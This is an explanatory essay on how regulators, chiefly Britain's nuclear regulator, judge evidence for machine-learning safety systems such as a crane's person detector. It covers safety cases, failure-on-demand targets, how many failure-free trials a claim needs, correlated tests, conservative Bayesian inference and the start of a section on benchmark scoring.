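# How trials, benchmarks and demonstrators build regulator confidence in machine-learning safety systems

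## What a regulator must decide about a machine-learning safety system

A machine-learning safety system protects people from harm and relies, for at least one step, on a model fitted to example data instead of programmed rule by rule. Developers have proposed such systems for inspecting reactor welds, guiding aircraft, driving cars and reading medical scans. In most of these industries a regulator, the public body that enforces safety law, must judge whether the evidence for a system is good enough before people depend on it. Much of that evidence comes from trials, which are planned runs of a system with recorded outcomes, and benchmarks, which score systems on one fixed task and data set. Companies and governments also fund demonstrators, working examples that they build and test but do not put into normal service.

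*3D Vision Based Anti-Collision System for Automatic Load Movements with Tower Cranes* (Schock-Schmidtke, Bernabé Caparrós and Fottner, 2025) describes a system from the Technical University of Munich that slows or stops a crane when its load is about to hit a person. Pairs of cameras on the crane's hook produce a three-dimensional cloud of points around the load. A neural network detects people in the cloud, and software computes the shortest distance between them and the load. The engineers tested the system only in a game engine, on a virtual building site where workers wander at random and the weather changes. It detected people accurately in clear weather but less well in fog and rain, which degrade stereo vision. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) covers a related approach that uses an overhead laser scanner in one indoor industrial workspace. The models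 were retrained on scans from that site, and the paper reports their accuracy by distance.

An operator who wants people to work near such a crane will need more than an accuracy figure to answer the regulator's questions. The regulator will ask how often the network misses a person who is in danger, as opposed to a person anywhere in view, whether the accuracy figure holds in the site's lighting and weather, and how much warning the system gives. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues developed a similar safety stop for a robot arm, and their paper, *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, allows for people walking at 1.6 metres a second. At that speed, a system that needs two seconds to recognise someone and halt the load must detect them more than three metres away, even before allowing for the load's own movement. The regulator will also want to know what else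 could prevent an injury if the system missed someone, such as a fence or a slow lifting speed, and whether anybody would notice the miss.

### How developers train a model, and what evidence goes missing

Developers train the crane's network by supervised learning. They collect a training set of many point clouds and label each one with the locations of the people in it. A game engine can add these labels automatically, which is one attraction of simulation. A training program repeatedly runs the model on an example, compares the output with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. During training, developers check progress on validation data, often a sample of the training set. They then fix the numbers and measure performance on test data, which should be completely independent of everything used before. If information from the training data leaks into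 the test data, the score will be too high.

Some systems continue to learn in service. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, mostly leaves them aside. The dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for the system's safety, would have to show that every change the system might make to itself is safe, and Adelard thinks this is infeasible in most cases. The discussion below also concerns models that developers freeze before deployment. Developers may still retrain a frozen model to produce a new version, but retraining alters its behaviour on all inputs, including those it previously handled correctly, so most of the testing has to be repeated.

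An assessor of conventional safety software can follow a chain of documents. Engineers specify what the system must do for every input, derive a design from the specification and write code from the design. Reviewers check each step against the one before it, and when they find a fault, programmers can fix the specific part that contains it.

Machine learning breaks this chain at its start. Kurzidem and colleagues ask what defines a human, and nobody can write a complete answer that covers a worker crouching behind a pallet or carrying a pipe. Adelard remarks that if somebody could, a conventional program would probably do the job. Developers therefore write a requirement such as "identify people" and use labelled examples to define the rest. The training data become the specification, so any gaps in the data are also gaps in the specification. Reviewers cannot trace a requirement to the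 part of the model that fulfils it, and for all but the simplest models, nobody can predict how correcting one error will affect the model's other outputs.

Published standards give regulators little help with these decisions. The machinery standards that Kurzidem and colleagues surveyed apply the same requirements to AI as to other software but give little guidance on which models, metrics or remedies would meet them. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification meant to help, was still in development when they wrote. The car industry has gone further with ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which sets out a repeated cycle of data collection, training, evaluation and mitigation. An older standard for low-speed automated driving, ISO 22737, excluded machine-learning sensors and specified about five tests.

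That leaves testing the finished model from outside. A tester of ordinary software can try values on either side of each threshold and reasonably assume that the values between thresholds behave alike. A neural network's output can change abruptly between two nearly identical images, so tests can miss defects that lie between test cases, and there are far too many possible images to try them all. Adelard concludes that in many cases no amount of testing is likely to give the confidence that assessors expect for a conventional component. This is the judgement of experienced assessors, not a measurement, and it concerns the model alone. Other equipment may catch the model's errors, in which case the regulator needs less evidence about the model itself.

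### Safety cases, claims and failure rates

In Britain the dutyholder carries the burden of proof. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and leaves dutyholders to choose and justify how they meet them. Its regime is also technology-neutral, so AI is subject to the same principles as any other technology, according to its April policy statement (ONR, 2024). At that date, no one in the country's civil nuclear sector had used AI to deliver a critical safety function.

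The dutyholder justifies the system with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument rests on safety claims, which are statements that apply under stated conditions and that evidence can support or refute. A usable claim for the crane might be that, in daylight without fog or rain and with the load moving at less than half a metre a second, the system stops the load in time on at least 99 of every 100 occasions when a person walks into its path. "The cameras detect people" is too vague. Poor results in fog do not refute the crane claim, because it excludes fog, but the dutyholder must then show what protects people in fog.

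British law requires dutyholders to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A dutyholder has to keep adding protection until the cost and trouble of the next measure would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. For ordinary software, following an accepted standard does much to show this. It is harder to show for a machine-learning component because, under ONR's principles, designers of safety systems should avoid complexity. The dutyholder will very likely have to explain why nothing simpler would do, and for the crane the obvious alternative is a fence with an interlocked gate. The comparison can also favour the machine-learning system, because if people have to work near moving loads and no fence is practicable, leaving out the cameras carries a risk too.

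A demand is an event that requires the safety system to act, in this case somebody walking into the load's path. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails to act when this happens. The crane claim above amounts to a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻², or one failure in a hundred demands on average. If people walk into the path fifty times a year, the site should expect a dangerous miss about once every two years, without counting any other protection.

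IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, divides these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below, from SIL 1 (10⁻¹ to 10⁻²) to SIL 4 (10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵). Each level also comes with recommended development and checking techniques. ONR prefers the word "integrity" to "reliability" because it covers robustness, fault tolerance and freedom from built-in errors as well as the hardware failure rate. Software does not wear out, but a fault in it stays dormant until a particular input triggers it, and two identical copies that receive that input will fail together.

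ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, ties these levels to three classes of equipment. Class 1 equipment performs the functions that matter most.

| Class | Range of probability of failure on demand | Techniques ONR expects at the outset | Best claim ONR will normally entertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | SIL 2 | 10⁻³ |
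| 3 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | SIL 1 | 10⁻² |

The figures are conservative, at a statistical confidence of 95 to 99 per cent. The ceiling of 10⁻⁴ applies to any single computer-based safety system, however good, because ONR considers that current techniques cannot justify a stronger claim.

### Britain's two-part test

ONR expects a robust justification for a computer-based system only when the dutyholder claims a probability of failure on demand lower than about 3 × 10⁻¹, or roughly one failure in three demands. The established way to justify such a claim has two parts, or "legs".

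The first leg is production excellence, a demonstration that the makers did everything well, from the initial specification to the commissioned system. It requires design practice in line with current standards, a modern quality management system and a testing programme that checks every function. The second leg is independent confidence-building measures. A team independent of the supplier searches the finished product for faults, preferably with methods unlike the supplier's own, and reviews the supplier's testing. If the team finds many faults, the dutyholder must correct them, check the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat as many of the independent checks as necessary. If one leg is especially strong, ONR may ask less of the other, but both must be sound.

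Machine learning makes production excellence harder to demonstrate for two reasons. Good practice is still unsettled, because development is experimental and varies with the algorithm and the data, so any list of approved steps may soon be out of date. Even an agreed list would give less assurance than it does for ordinary software. Each stage of ordinary software development exposes mistakes in the stage before, because engineers can compare the code with the design and the design with the specification, but they cannot make these comparisons for a trained model.

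The independent leg is also weaker. The independent team can use static analysis, which examines program code without running it, to show that the software executing the model will not crash, but not to find out whether the model recognises a crouching worker. For that, the team depends mostly on tests of the model from outside, which have the limits already described.

How much this matters depends on what the two legs are for. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), another report that Adelard wrote for ONR, finds that the guidance can be read in three ways. On the first reading, each leg shows by itself that the software is fit for purpose, and two different demonstrations are better than one. On the second, production excellence shows fitness and the independent team looks for weak spots. On the third, production excellence shows only that the process and its documents are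 good, and the independent measures have to establish fitness. The second reading is the most difficult for a machine-learning system because it relies mainly on production excellence, the leg that has lost most of its support. On the other two, a strong independent assessment could in principle establish fitness. Trials and benchmarks would then provide much more of the evidence than they do for a conventional trip system, and the regulator would have to assess their quality as a separate question.

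### The route maps of 2021 and 2026

In the nuclear industry, this question took its present form in the 2021 report. ONR had asked Adelard whether ONR's existing rules would suit AI, and Adelard answered that the principles were sound but needed new interpretation and guidance. It recommended work on a regulatory framework for AI, system architecture and data, standards, and capability within both industry and ONR. On capability, it urged ONR to take "an active lead in research, trials and benchmarking" and listed "confidence building technologies" among the subjects for research.

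In March 2026 the consultancy revisited the plan. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) keeps the four areas, the call for trials and benchmarking, and the same three overlapping phases:

- Phase 1, one to two years: identify the gaps, develop the regulatory framework and find out what industry wants to deploy.
- Phase 2, one to five years: update ONR's principles, accept the first low-integrity systems and try out assurance techniques on real examples in nuclear settings.
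- Phase 3, three to ten years: justify more critical uses, such as machine-learning systems in control rooms, at larger scale and lower cost.

Adelard judged the industry to be "still in the early stages of Phase 1" almost five years after first proposing that the phase last one to two years. The plan has clearly slipped, though Adelard warned in 2021 that the timescales could change. It now says the pace depends on industry's appetite for AI and the speed of research. It still lists the limits of testing AI systems, and the alternatives to testing, as subjects for research.

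The 2026 route map also grades the risk of a deployment on two scales, which helps to decide how much evidence a regulator should ask for. The first scale grades risk by autonomy, as low where the system only informs or advises an operator, medium where it has limited control and high where it acts by itself. These grades are relative, and Adelard points out that an advisory system could still be dangerous if it misled operators about a critical decision. The second scale combines the effect of a failure with the chance of anyone noticing it.

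| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional monitors or people can detect the failure | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failure is hard or impossible to detect | Low | Medium | High |

When the crane's network misses a worker, its output is identical to its output for an empty yard, so neither a conventional monitor nor a distant operator has any reason to intervene. A needless stop is obvious at once. The two kinds of error therefore need different evidence, even though one model makes both, and a single accuracy score that combines them hides the one that matters more. A system that can only slow or stop a crane under a human driver has limited control. The Munich design is for a crane that moves loads automatically, so it sits closer to the top of the autonomy scale.

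The second scale leaves out frequency, because Adelard considers it hard to estimate how often a model will fail on inputs unlike its training data. A regulator can therefore use the grading to decide where to be demanding, but not as a substitute for a probability of failure on demand. In 2021 Adelard sketched four levels of "assurance challenge", with an autonomous crane that detects objects automatically in the highest. By 2026 it advised against discrete levels, because the difficulty of assurance depends on how far people can understand and verify the particular model, and because techniques are changing fast. It still advises starting with simple, less critical uses, and working on systems with limited control before fully autonomous ones.

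### Evidence about a system and competence in the regulator

Adelard puts its call for trials and benchmarking under the heading of building capability. That can mean the regulator's own capability and framework, or techniques that generate and analyse evidence for safety cases, and Adelard's 2026 summary table gives each a separate row. A trial or benchmark may improve one without doing much for the other.

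Suppose a dutyholder stages a thousand approaches to the crane with dummies, in known weather, and records every stop and every miss. The results are evidence about the system, and they raise or lower confidence in a stated claim, meaning the probability, given the evidence, that the claim is true. Now suppose that ONR inspectors spend a month with the developers and watch a few dozen runs. They learn that stereo cameras struggle in rain, that results broken down by distance are more informative than an average, and which records to request. This makes them better judges of every such system they assess, but it hardly changes the probability that this crane meets its claim.

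Regulatory sandboxes are time-limited exercises in which regulators and developers examine a proposed use together, outside a formal licensing decision. ONR says they help dutyholders make informed decisions about deployment and help it understand how best to regulate, but neither benefit is a measured failure rate.

The word "confidence" can refer to a regulator's understanding of the technology or to its evidence that a particular system is safe, so the two are easy to confuse. An inspector who has worked alongside a development team may well feel more confident, and rightly so about knowing what to ask. But permission to operate a crane in rain requires trials in rain, and a regulator that knows this will refuse until someone has run them. The opposite failure can occur when a supplier gives a large, careful set of test results to a regulator whose staff cannot tell whether the test data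 resemble the site.

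## How many failure-free trials a failure-rate claim needs

Suppose the crane's dutyholder sends dummies into the path of the load, and the system stops the load every time. Each approach is one demand. If the system fails each demand with probability p, independently of the others, it passes n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails once in a thousand demands on average would pass 100 in a row about 90 per cent of the time, so 100 passes are weak evidence of a lower failure rate. It would pass 2,995 in a row slightly less than 5 per cent of the time.

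Testers turn this into a rule. They choose a confidence level C and reject a failure probability p once a clean record of that length would have a chance of 1 − C or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Any higher value of p makes a failure-free record even less likely, so the test rejects those values too. For small p, the rule requires about 3/p failure-free demands at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/p at 99 per cent.

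| Claimed limit on p | Passes needed at 95% | Passes needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If each staged approach takes two minutes, 2,995 of them take 100 hours and 46,050 take 64 days of continuous testing. Waiting for real demands is impractical, because a site with fifty a year would need 60 years to collect 2,995. Testers in the nuclear industry have faced the same problem. The hard-wired secondary part of the protection system at the Sizewell B power station had a target of 10⁻⁴. For that target, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, put the requirement at between 10,000 and 100,000 tests for 99 per cent confidence.

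The percentage in this rule means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent (or 1 per cent) chance of passing every test. It is not the probability that the claim is true. To calculate that, an assessor needs a starting belief about p, which Bayes' theorem then updates. An assessor who starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely reaches 99 per cent for the 10⁻³ claim after 4,602 passes, one fewer than the classical rule requires. But that starting belief gives the system an even chance of failing on more than half its demands, which hardly anyone would believe of a finished safety product.

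### What one failure costs

A system with p = 10⁻⁴, ten times better than a 10⁻³ claim requires, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 demands, and so of failing this test. To have a 95 per cent chance of no failures, a system would need a failure probability below about 1 in 58,000 per demand.

The dutyholder can allow for this by planning a longer test that tolerates one failure. The chance of seeing at most one failure in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and for p = 10⁻³ this drops below 5 per cent at 4,742 demands and below 1 per cent at 6,636. Allowing for one failure therefore lengthens the test by more than half at 95 per cent confidence. The dutyholder has to decide this before testing starts. If testers set out to run 2,995 demands, see one failure and then extend the run to 4,742, the combined procedure accepts a system with p = 10⁻³ about 7.6 per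 cent of the time instead of 5.

These figures also assume that the fault stays in the system, but in practice engineers repair it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recall a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume the repair achieved nothing than to discard the old results and start again from zero. Their example is a claim that the software has at least a 99 per cent chance of handling its next 46 demands. An assessor who starts with equal belief in every value of p needs 4,602 demands if none fails, 9,229 in total if one fails and 13,855 if two do. Restarting after a failure would always require fewer further tests than keeping it on the record.

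### Four conditions that machine learning strains

The formula holds only if the test demands arise as they would in operation, their outcomes are independent, somebody can reliably tell a pass from a failure, and the system does not change. The "95 per cent" in a result accounts only for chance in sampling the test demands. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, separate this statistical doubt from the doubt that an assumption is wrong, and treat how to combine the two mathematically as a research topic.

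**Test demands representative of operation.** Suppose the crane's network misses one upright person in 100,000 but one crouching person in 50. If every test dummy stands upright, the network has a 97 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 tests. On a site where one demand in ten involves a crouching person, it will miss about one person in 500, twice the rate that the tests seemed to exclude. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because they did not know how to measure the stress that an environment puts on software. Neural networks make this harder, because a weak spot could be a posture or jacket colour that nobody thought to vary.

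A failure-rate claim needs a reliable way to decide whether each outcome was correct, which testers call the test oracle. If the oracle notices only half of the failures, 2,995 demands with no recorded failure support a limit of 2 × 10⁻³, not 10⁻³. Staged approaches are easy to judge because the testers know where the dummy is. Records from service are harder to judge, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain for vehicles in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. When a safety monitor brakes, it changes what happens next, so analysts must reconstruct what would have happened without braking to decide whether it was necessary, and the answer depends on their model. If the system misses a person who then steps out of the way in time, the records may not show the failure.

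The formula applies only to an unchanged system. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad repair could raise the failure rate without limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time afterwards. Retraining a network carries this risk on every input, so the earlier version's passes no longer count and the tally restarts at zero. The failure that prompted the retraining is still evidence against the development process. The testers also can't reuse any demand that went into the new training set, so each time the network fails and is retrained, they need another 2,995 new demands to support a 10⁻³ claim.

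*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tries to reuse part of a failure-free record after operating conditions change. In its example, a driverless vehicle has operated without failure through the winter and moves on to summer conditions. The assessor is 90 per cent sure that failure is no more likely in summer, because bad weather is rarer. Under a cautious calculation based on that belief, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. Adding more winter evidence soon stops helping, because it cannot remove the 10 per cent doubt about whether the comparison holds. The vehicle itself does not change in this example. The paper mentions retraining as a similar kind of change but leaves changes to the system for future work. After retraining, it would be harder to justify 90 per cent confidence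 that failure is no more likely than before.

### Correlated tests

Independence of trials is the condition that testers most easily violate without noticing. A frozen network gives the same output for the same image, so replaying a recorded approach adds no information. Three thousand runs with ten dummies, in the same few poses and the same light, may amount to a few dozen tests repeated many times.

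Misses also cluster in time. Adelard's 2021 report for ONR examines software that tracks pedestrians through video. The most accurate tracker listed missed 24 per cent of all appearances of a person in a frame, and it lost 22 per cent of people for more than four-fifths of their time in view. Very few people would go untracked for that long if each miss were independent of the last. Extra frames of one person therefore cannot replace extra demands.

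Salako and Zhao showed in 2022 that dependence between test results can have a large effect even when failures are rare or absent. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) had recorded a belief among specialists that the effect was negligible in such cases, and asked for further study. Salako and Zhao's model has two parameters: x, the probability of failure on any one demand, and λ, the probability that another failure follows a failure. When λ equals x, the tests are independent. When λ equals 1, every later test has the same result as the first, so a system with a failure probability just above 10⁻⁴ passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999.

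They then imagined three assessors who held different beliefs about a target of 10⁻⁴ but shared a slight doubt that the tests were independent. Each gave a 5 per cent chance to positive correlation, where failures tend to cluster, and 5 per cent to negative correlation, where they tend to alternate with passes. For each assessor, Salako and Zhao calculated the lowest confidence in the target consistent with these beliefs as the passes accumulated. At first it rose almost exactly as it would for independent tests. Then it lagged behind, reached a peak and fell towards zero. They proved that this fall always happens eventually if the assessor allows any chance of positive correlation. Doubt about negative correlation had no visible effect.

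As a failure-free record lengthens, a flawed test becomes a better explanation for it than a good system. Even a good system, with a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per test, has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, while a flawed test that repeats itself would almost certainly produce such a record.

This result assumes that the system cannot be perfect. If the assessor gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, Salako and Zhao's preliminary results are much closer to the ordinary ones. That probability is easier to justify for a short, simple program than for a neural network that recognises people. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the analysis to records that contain failures, and works out separate worst cases for consecutive and isolated failures. Beyond some point, further passes of the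 same kind add nothing, so a dutyholder gains more from varying the tests and showing why their outcomes should be independent.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Some industries need much lower rates than 10⁻⁴. The best-known requirement is for civil airliners, whose designers must keep catastrophic failure conditions below 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini considered this reasonable, because it still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They showed that, for an assessor with no prior view, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t) chance of surviving a further t hours. Its chance of surviving another t₀ hours is therefore one half, so an assessor who wants even odds of 10⁹ failure-free hours must first observe that many, which would take about 114,000 years.

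Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion that year using classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers should expect to wait more than a million years for a single failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. The same arithmetic produces impractical test mileages for driverless cars.

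Butler and Finelli examined whether programmers could remove faults until software became reliable enough, then predict its failure rate from the trend. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows because the faults that cause errors most often are found and removed first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

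Butler and Finelli noted an exception that matters for protection systems. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, a demonstration at the aviation level takes only 16 days. They warned that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking the answers also takes time. Still, a system that acts on rare demands is far easier to test than one that controls an aircraft continuously, which is why testing 46,050 demands is feasible.

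The 1993 argument still stands, but its practical effect has changed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheap computers had made very long simulated test runs feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator and the oracle can be trusted. They also rejected the common reading that their 1993 paper had set a fixed limit of about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can claim. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, needed a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per demand, compared with 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B.

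Another response is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers an aircraft type that may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in its lifetime but has had only about 1,000 test flights at certification. The tests cannot support a claim about the whole lifetime, but together with evidence from development they may support one about the first six months of a small fleet. Six failure-free months then support a claim about the next six, with more aircraft. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini formally modelled this "bootstrapping" in 2022. The approach needs a stable design, so retraining a network every few months would keep interrupting it. The risk is also most uncertain for the first users.

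Specialists still disagree about whether to put numbers on software failure at all. The 2011 article describes respected practitioners who regard such numbers as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion, and others who defended certification without numerical proof because 10⁻⁹ is impossible to prove. Littlewood and Strigini answered that a dispute over which practices give safer systems is itself a dispute about how often accidents will happen. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that measurement is possible in at least one real case, though unlikely to be practical in every one. It adds that where measurement is possible, a dutyholder who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical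 testing at its strictest integrity level but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) defends formal arguments because they expose outlandish claims and often lead to a more modest claim that the available evidence can support.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Dutyholders rarely come to a test knowing nothing about the system. They know how they built it, what earlier tests showed and how similar products performed. Ordinary Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible value of p, and few assessors could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood, Povyakalo and Wright introduced in 2011, asks for one or two statements about p and assumes the worst about everything else. In its simplest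 form it works as follows:

1. Before the test, the assessor states a probability θ that p is no greater than some small value ε. The assessor does not say how the belief is spread below ε, or where the remaining 1 − θ lies.
2. The system passes n demands without failure, and the assessor wants the probability that p is no greater than the claimed limit b, where b is larger than ε.
3. Many complete priors agree with the assessor's one statement. The method looks for the one that gives the claim the least support after the test.
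4. Within the good region, the least helpful place for the belief θ is at ε itself, because a system with p = ε is the least likely of the good ones to produce a clean record. This contributes θ(1 − ε)ⁿ.
5. The most damaging place for the remaining belief is just above b. A system there breaks the claim, but only just, so it is the likeliest of the bad ones to pass every test. This contributes (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ.

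Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence that the assessor's statement allows:

confidence that p ≤ b = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

An assessor might be 90 per cent sure that p is at most 10⁻⁴ and want to claim that it is at most 10⁻³. In the worst case, the remaining 10 per cent of belief sits just above 10⁻³. After 1,000 passes, the term for a system at 10⁻⁴ is 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814 and the term for one just above 10⁻³ is 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037, so confidence in the claim is at least 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037), or 95.7 per cent. This lower bound reaches 99 per cent after 2,663 passes, compared with 4,603 under the classical rule. The remaining 1 per cent of doubt can still account for most of the system's expected failure rate, which matters when a safety case combines several kinds of evidence.

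The answer is sensitive to θ. The table keeps ε at 10⁻⁴ and b at 10⁻³.

| Prior confidence θ that p ≤ 10⁻⁴ | Passes for 95% | Passes for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,270 | 5,103 |
| 0.7 | 2,329 | 4,162 |
| 0.9 | 830 | 2,663 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1,834 |

If the assessor's prior confidence in the claim, θ, is 0.5, the method requires more tests than the classical rule. If θ is 0.95, the assessor is 95 per cent confident before the first test. A thousand passes multiply the odds in favour of the claim by about 2.5, whatever the prior. That raises confidence from 90 to 95.7 per cent, or from 50 to only 71 per cent.

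A single failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, however many passes follow. This is because the assessor's statement is compatible with a belief that a good system never fails, in which case one failure rules out the good system. To prevent this, the assessor must also justify a minimum value for p. If that minimum is 10⁻⁵ in the example and one of the 1,000 demands fails, the confidence is about 19 per cent instead of 95.7 per cent, and the system needs about 5,400 demands in total to reach 95 per cent, instead of 830.

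Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper shows that the kind of failure also matters. It considers a classifier that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and an assessor who has justified a minimum for the total failure probability but not for each kind. If the log records only "one failure", a long enough failure-free run can restore the assessor's confidence. If the log shows that the failure was a miss, no failure-free run can restore it, because the assessor's beliefs allow that a good system fails only by false alarm. An assessor with a vaguer log would therefore reach a more favourable conclusion, even while reasoning cautiously. So the crane's log should distinguish missed people from needless stops, and the dutyholder should justify a minimum rate for each.

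The 2021 report for ONR recommends the method and praises its "absolute conservatism". It argues that the method fits ONR's principles, which allow the use of precedents where reliability data are missing and ask for a margin of conservatism. Salako and Muhammad (2025) dispute that the conservatism is absolute, because the result is the worst case only for a particular claim, statistical model and set of beliefs, and the model usually assumes that tests are independent. They also show that an ordinary prior can hide how much it assumes. For the claim about the next 46 demands, the assessor who treated every p as equally likely needed 4,602 passes. An assessor who commits only to three statements that agree with that prior, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs 46,861.

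### Where the prior confidence could come from

For a neural network, then, much depends on whether anyone can honestly say "I am 90 per cent sure that p is at most 10⁻⁴" before the test begins. Salako and Muhammad distinguish ε, which can come from the engineering target, from θ, the assessor's belief that the developers met that target. Developers may blur the two, but setting a strict target is not evidence of having met it.

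Evidence from development is the usual candidate. Zhao and colleagues divide a network's error into three parts. The first is irreducible, because people would label some images differently. The second arises because the chosen type of network cannot represent the best possible answer, and the third because training did not find the best network of that type. Careful design and training reduce the last two, so records of that work should raise the assessor's confidence. Zhao and colleagues call this link an initial idea, and it does not produce a figure. They also consider formal verification, which can prove that small changes to a particular image will not alter the network's answer, but they note that such proofs alone cannot justify a claim about the whole system.

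A track record comes closer to giving a figure for θ. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who knows only that a development method has succeeded on all s earlier products. The probability that it succeeds again is (s + 1) ÷ (s + 2), so θ = 0.9 takes eight successes out of eight. Success here means a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴. Showing this by testing at 99 per cent confidence would take 46,050 failure-free demands per network, or 368,400 for all eight, to save 1,940 demands on the ninth. The argument therefore reduces total testing only if the earlier networks already have long and well-recorded service. They must also resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

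Evidence about neural networks that detect people does not support a high θ either. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six data sets, which found that the state of the art at the time made persistent errors in all conditions, and they use such findings to justify a minimum value for p. According to the 2021 report for ONR, even the best object detectors rarely found more than 90 per cent of objects in a single image. A person walking towards a crane appears in many images, so the failure rate per demand can be lower, but persistent misses limit the gain. An assessor who starts from 90 per cent confidence in 10⁻⁴ needs a specific reason to believe that this network, in this yard, is about a thousand times better.

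When records are thin, assessors can ask experts. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal elicitation, in which experts follow a set procedure that makes their judgements traceable and less prone to bias. They point to its use in the American nuclear risk study NUREG-1150. The procedure improves expert opinions but does not make them measurements. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, similarly argues that numerical confidence in safety arguments in general rests on uncertain and subjective inputs.

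A regulator can reasonably ask that the evidence behind θ be separate from the n demands in the test, so that the same passes are not counted twice. It can also ask the dutyholder to repeat the calculation with every value of θ that a competent sceptic might defend. If the claim holds at θ = 0.9 but not at the sceptic's 0.5, the dutyholder can run the remaining 2,440 demands needed for 99 per cent confidence, or claim a weaker limit.

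## How a benchmark score is produced and what distorts it

The calculation for failure-free trials uses the number of whole demands, in each of which the crane either stops in time or does not. Developers of neural networks more often report a benchmark score. The supplier of the crane's person detector might say that it reaches an average precision of 57 per cent on COCO, a set of everyday photographs that researchers use to compare object detectors. That score depends on a series of decisions made without cranes in mind.

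COCO's organisers set the task of finding every object of 80 kinds in a photograph and drawing a box around each one. They collected the photographs from Flickr, an image-sharing site, and had people mark and name the objects. These labels are the answer key, or ground truth. The organisers then split the images, and the 2017 edition has about 118,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 40,000 for testing. A scoring rule turns the detector's boxes into a number, and developers choose which images to report it for. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) point out in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* that some papers report COCO results on the test images, which only a central server can score, and others on the validation images, which developers commonly add to their training data.

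### Precision, recall and overlap

Suppose the test images from the crane's yard show 200 people. The network draws 180 boxes, of which 160 contain a person and 20 contain a bollard or a shadow. Precision is the share of its boxes that contain a person, 160 ÷ 180 = 0.89. Recall is the share of people it finds, 160 ÷ 200 = 0.80. The 40 people the network missed do not affect precision, and the 20 false alarms do not affect recall.

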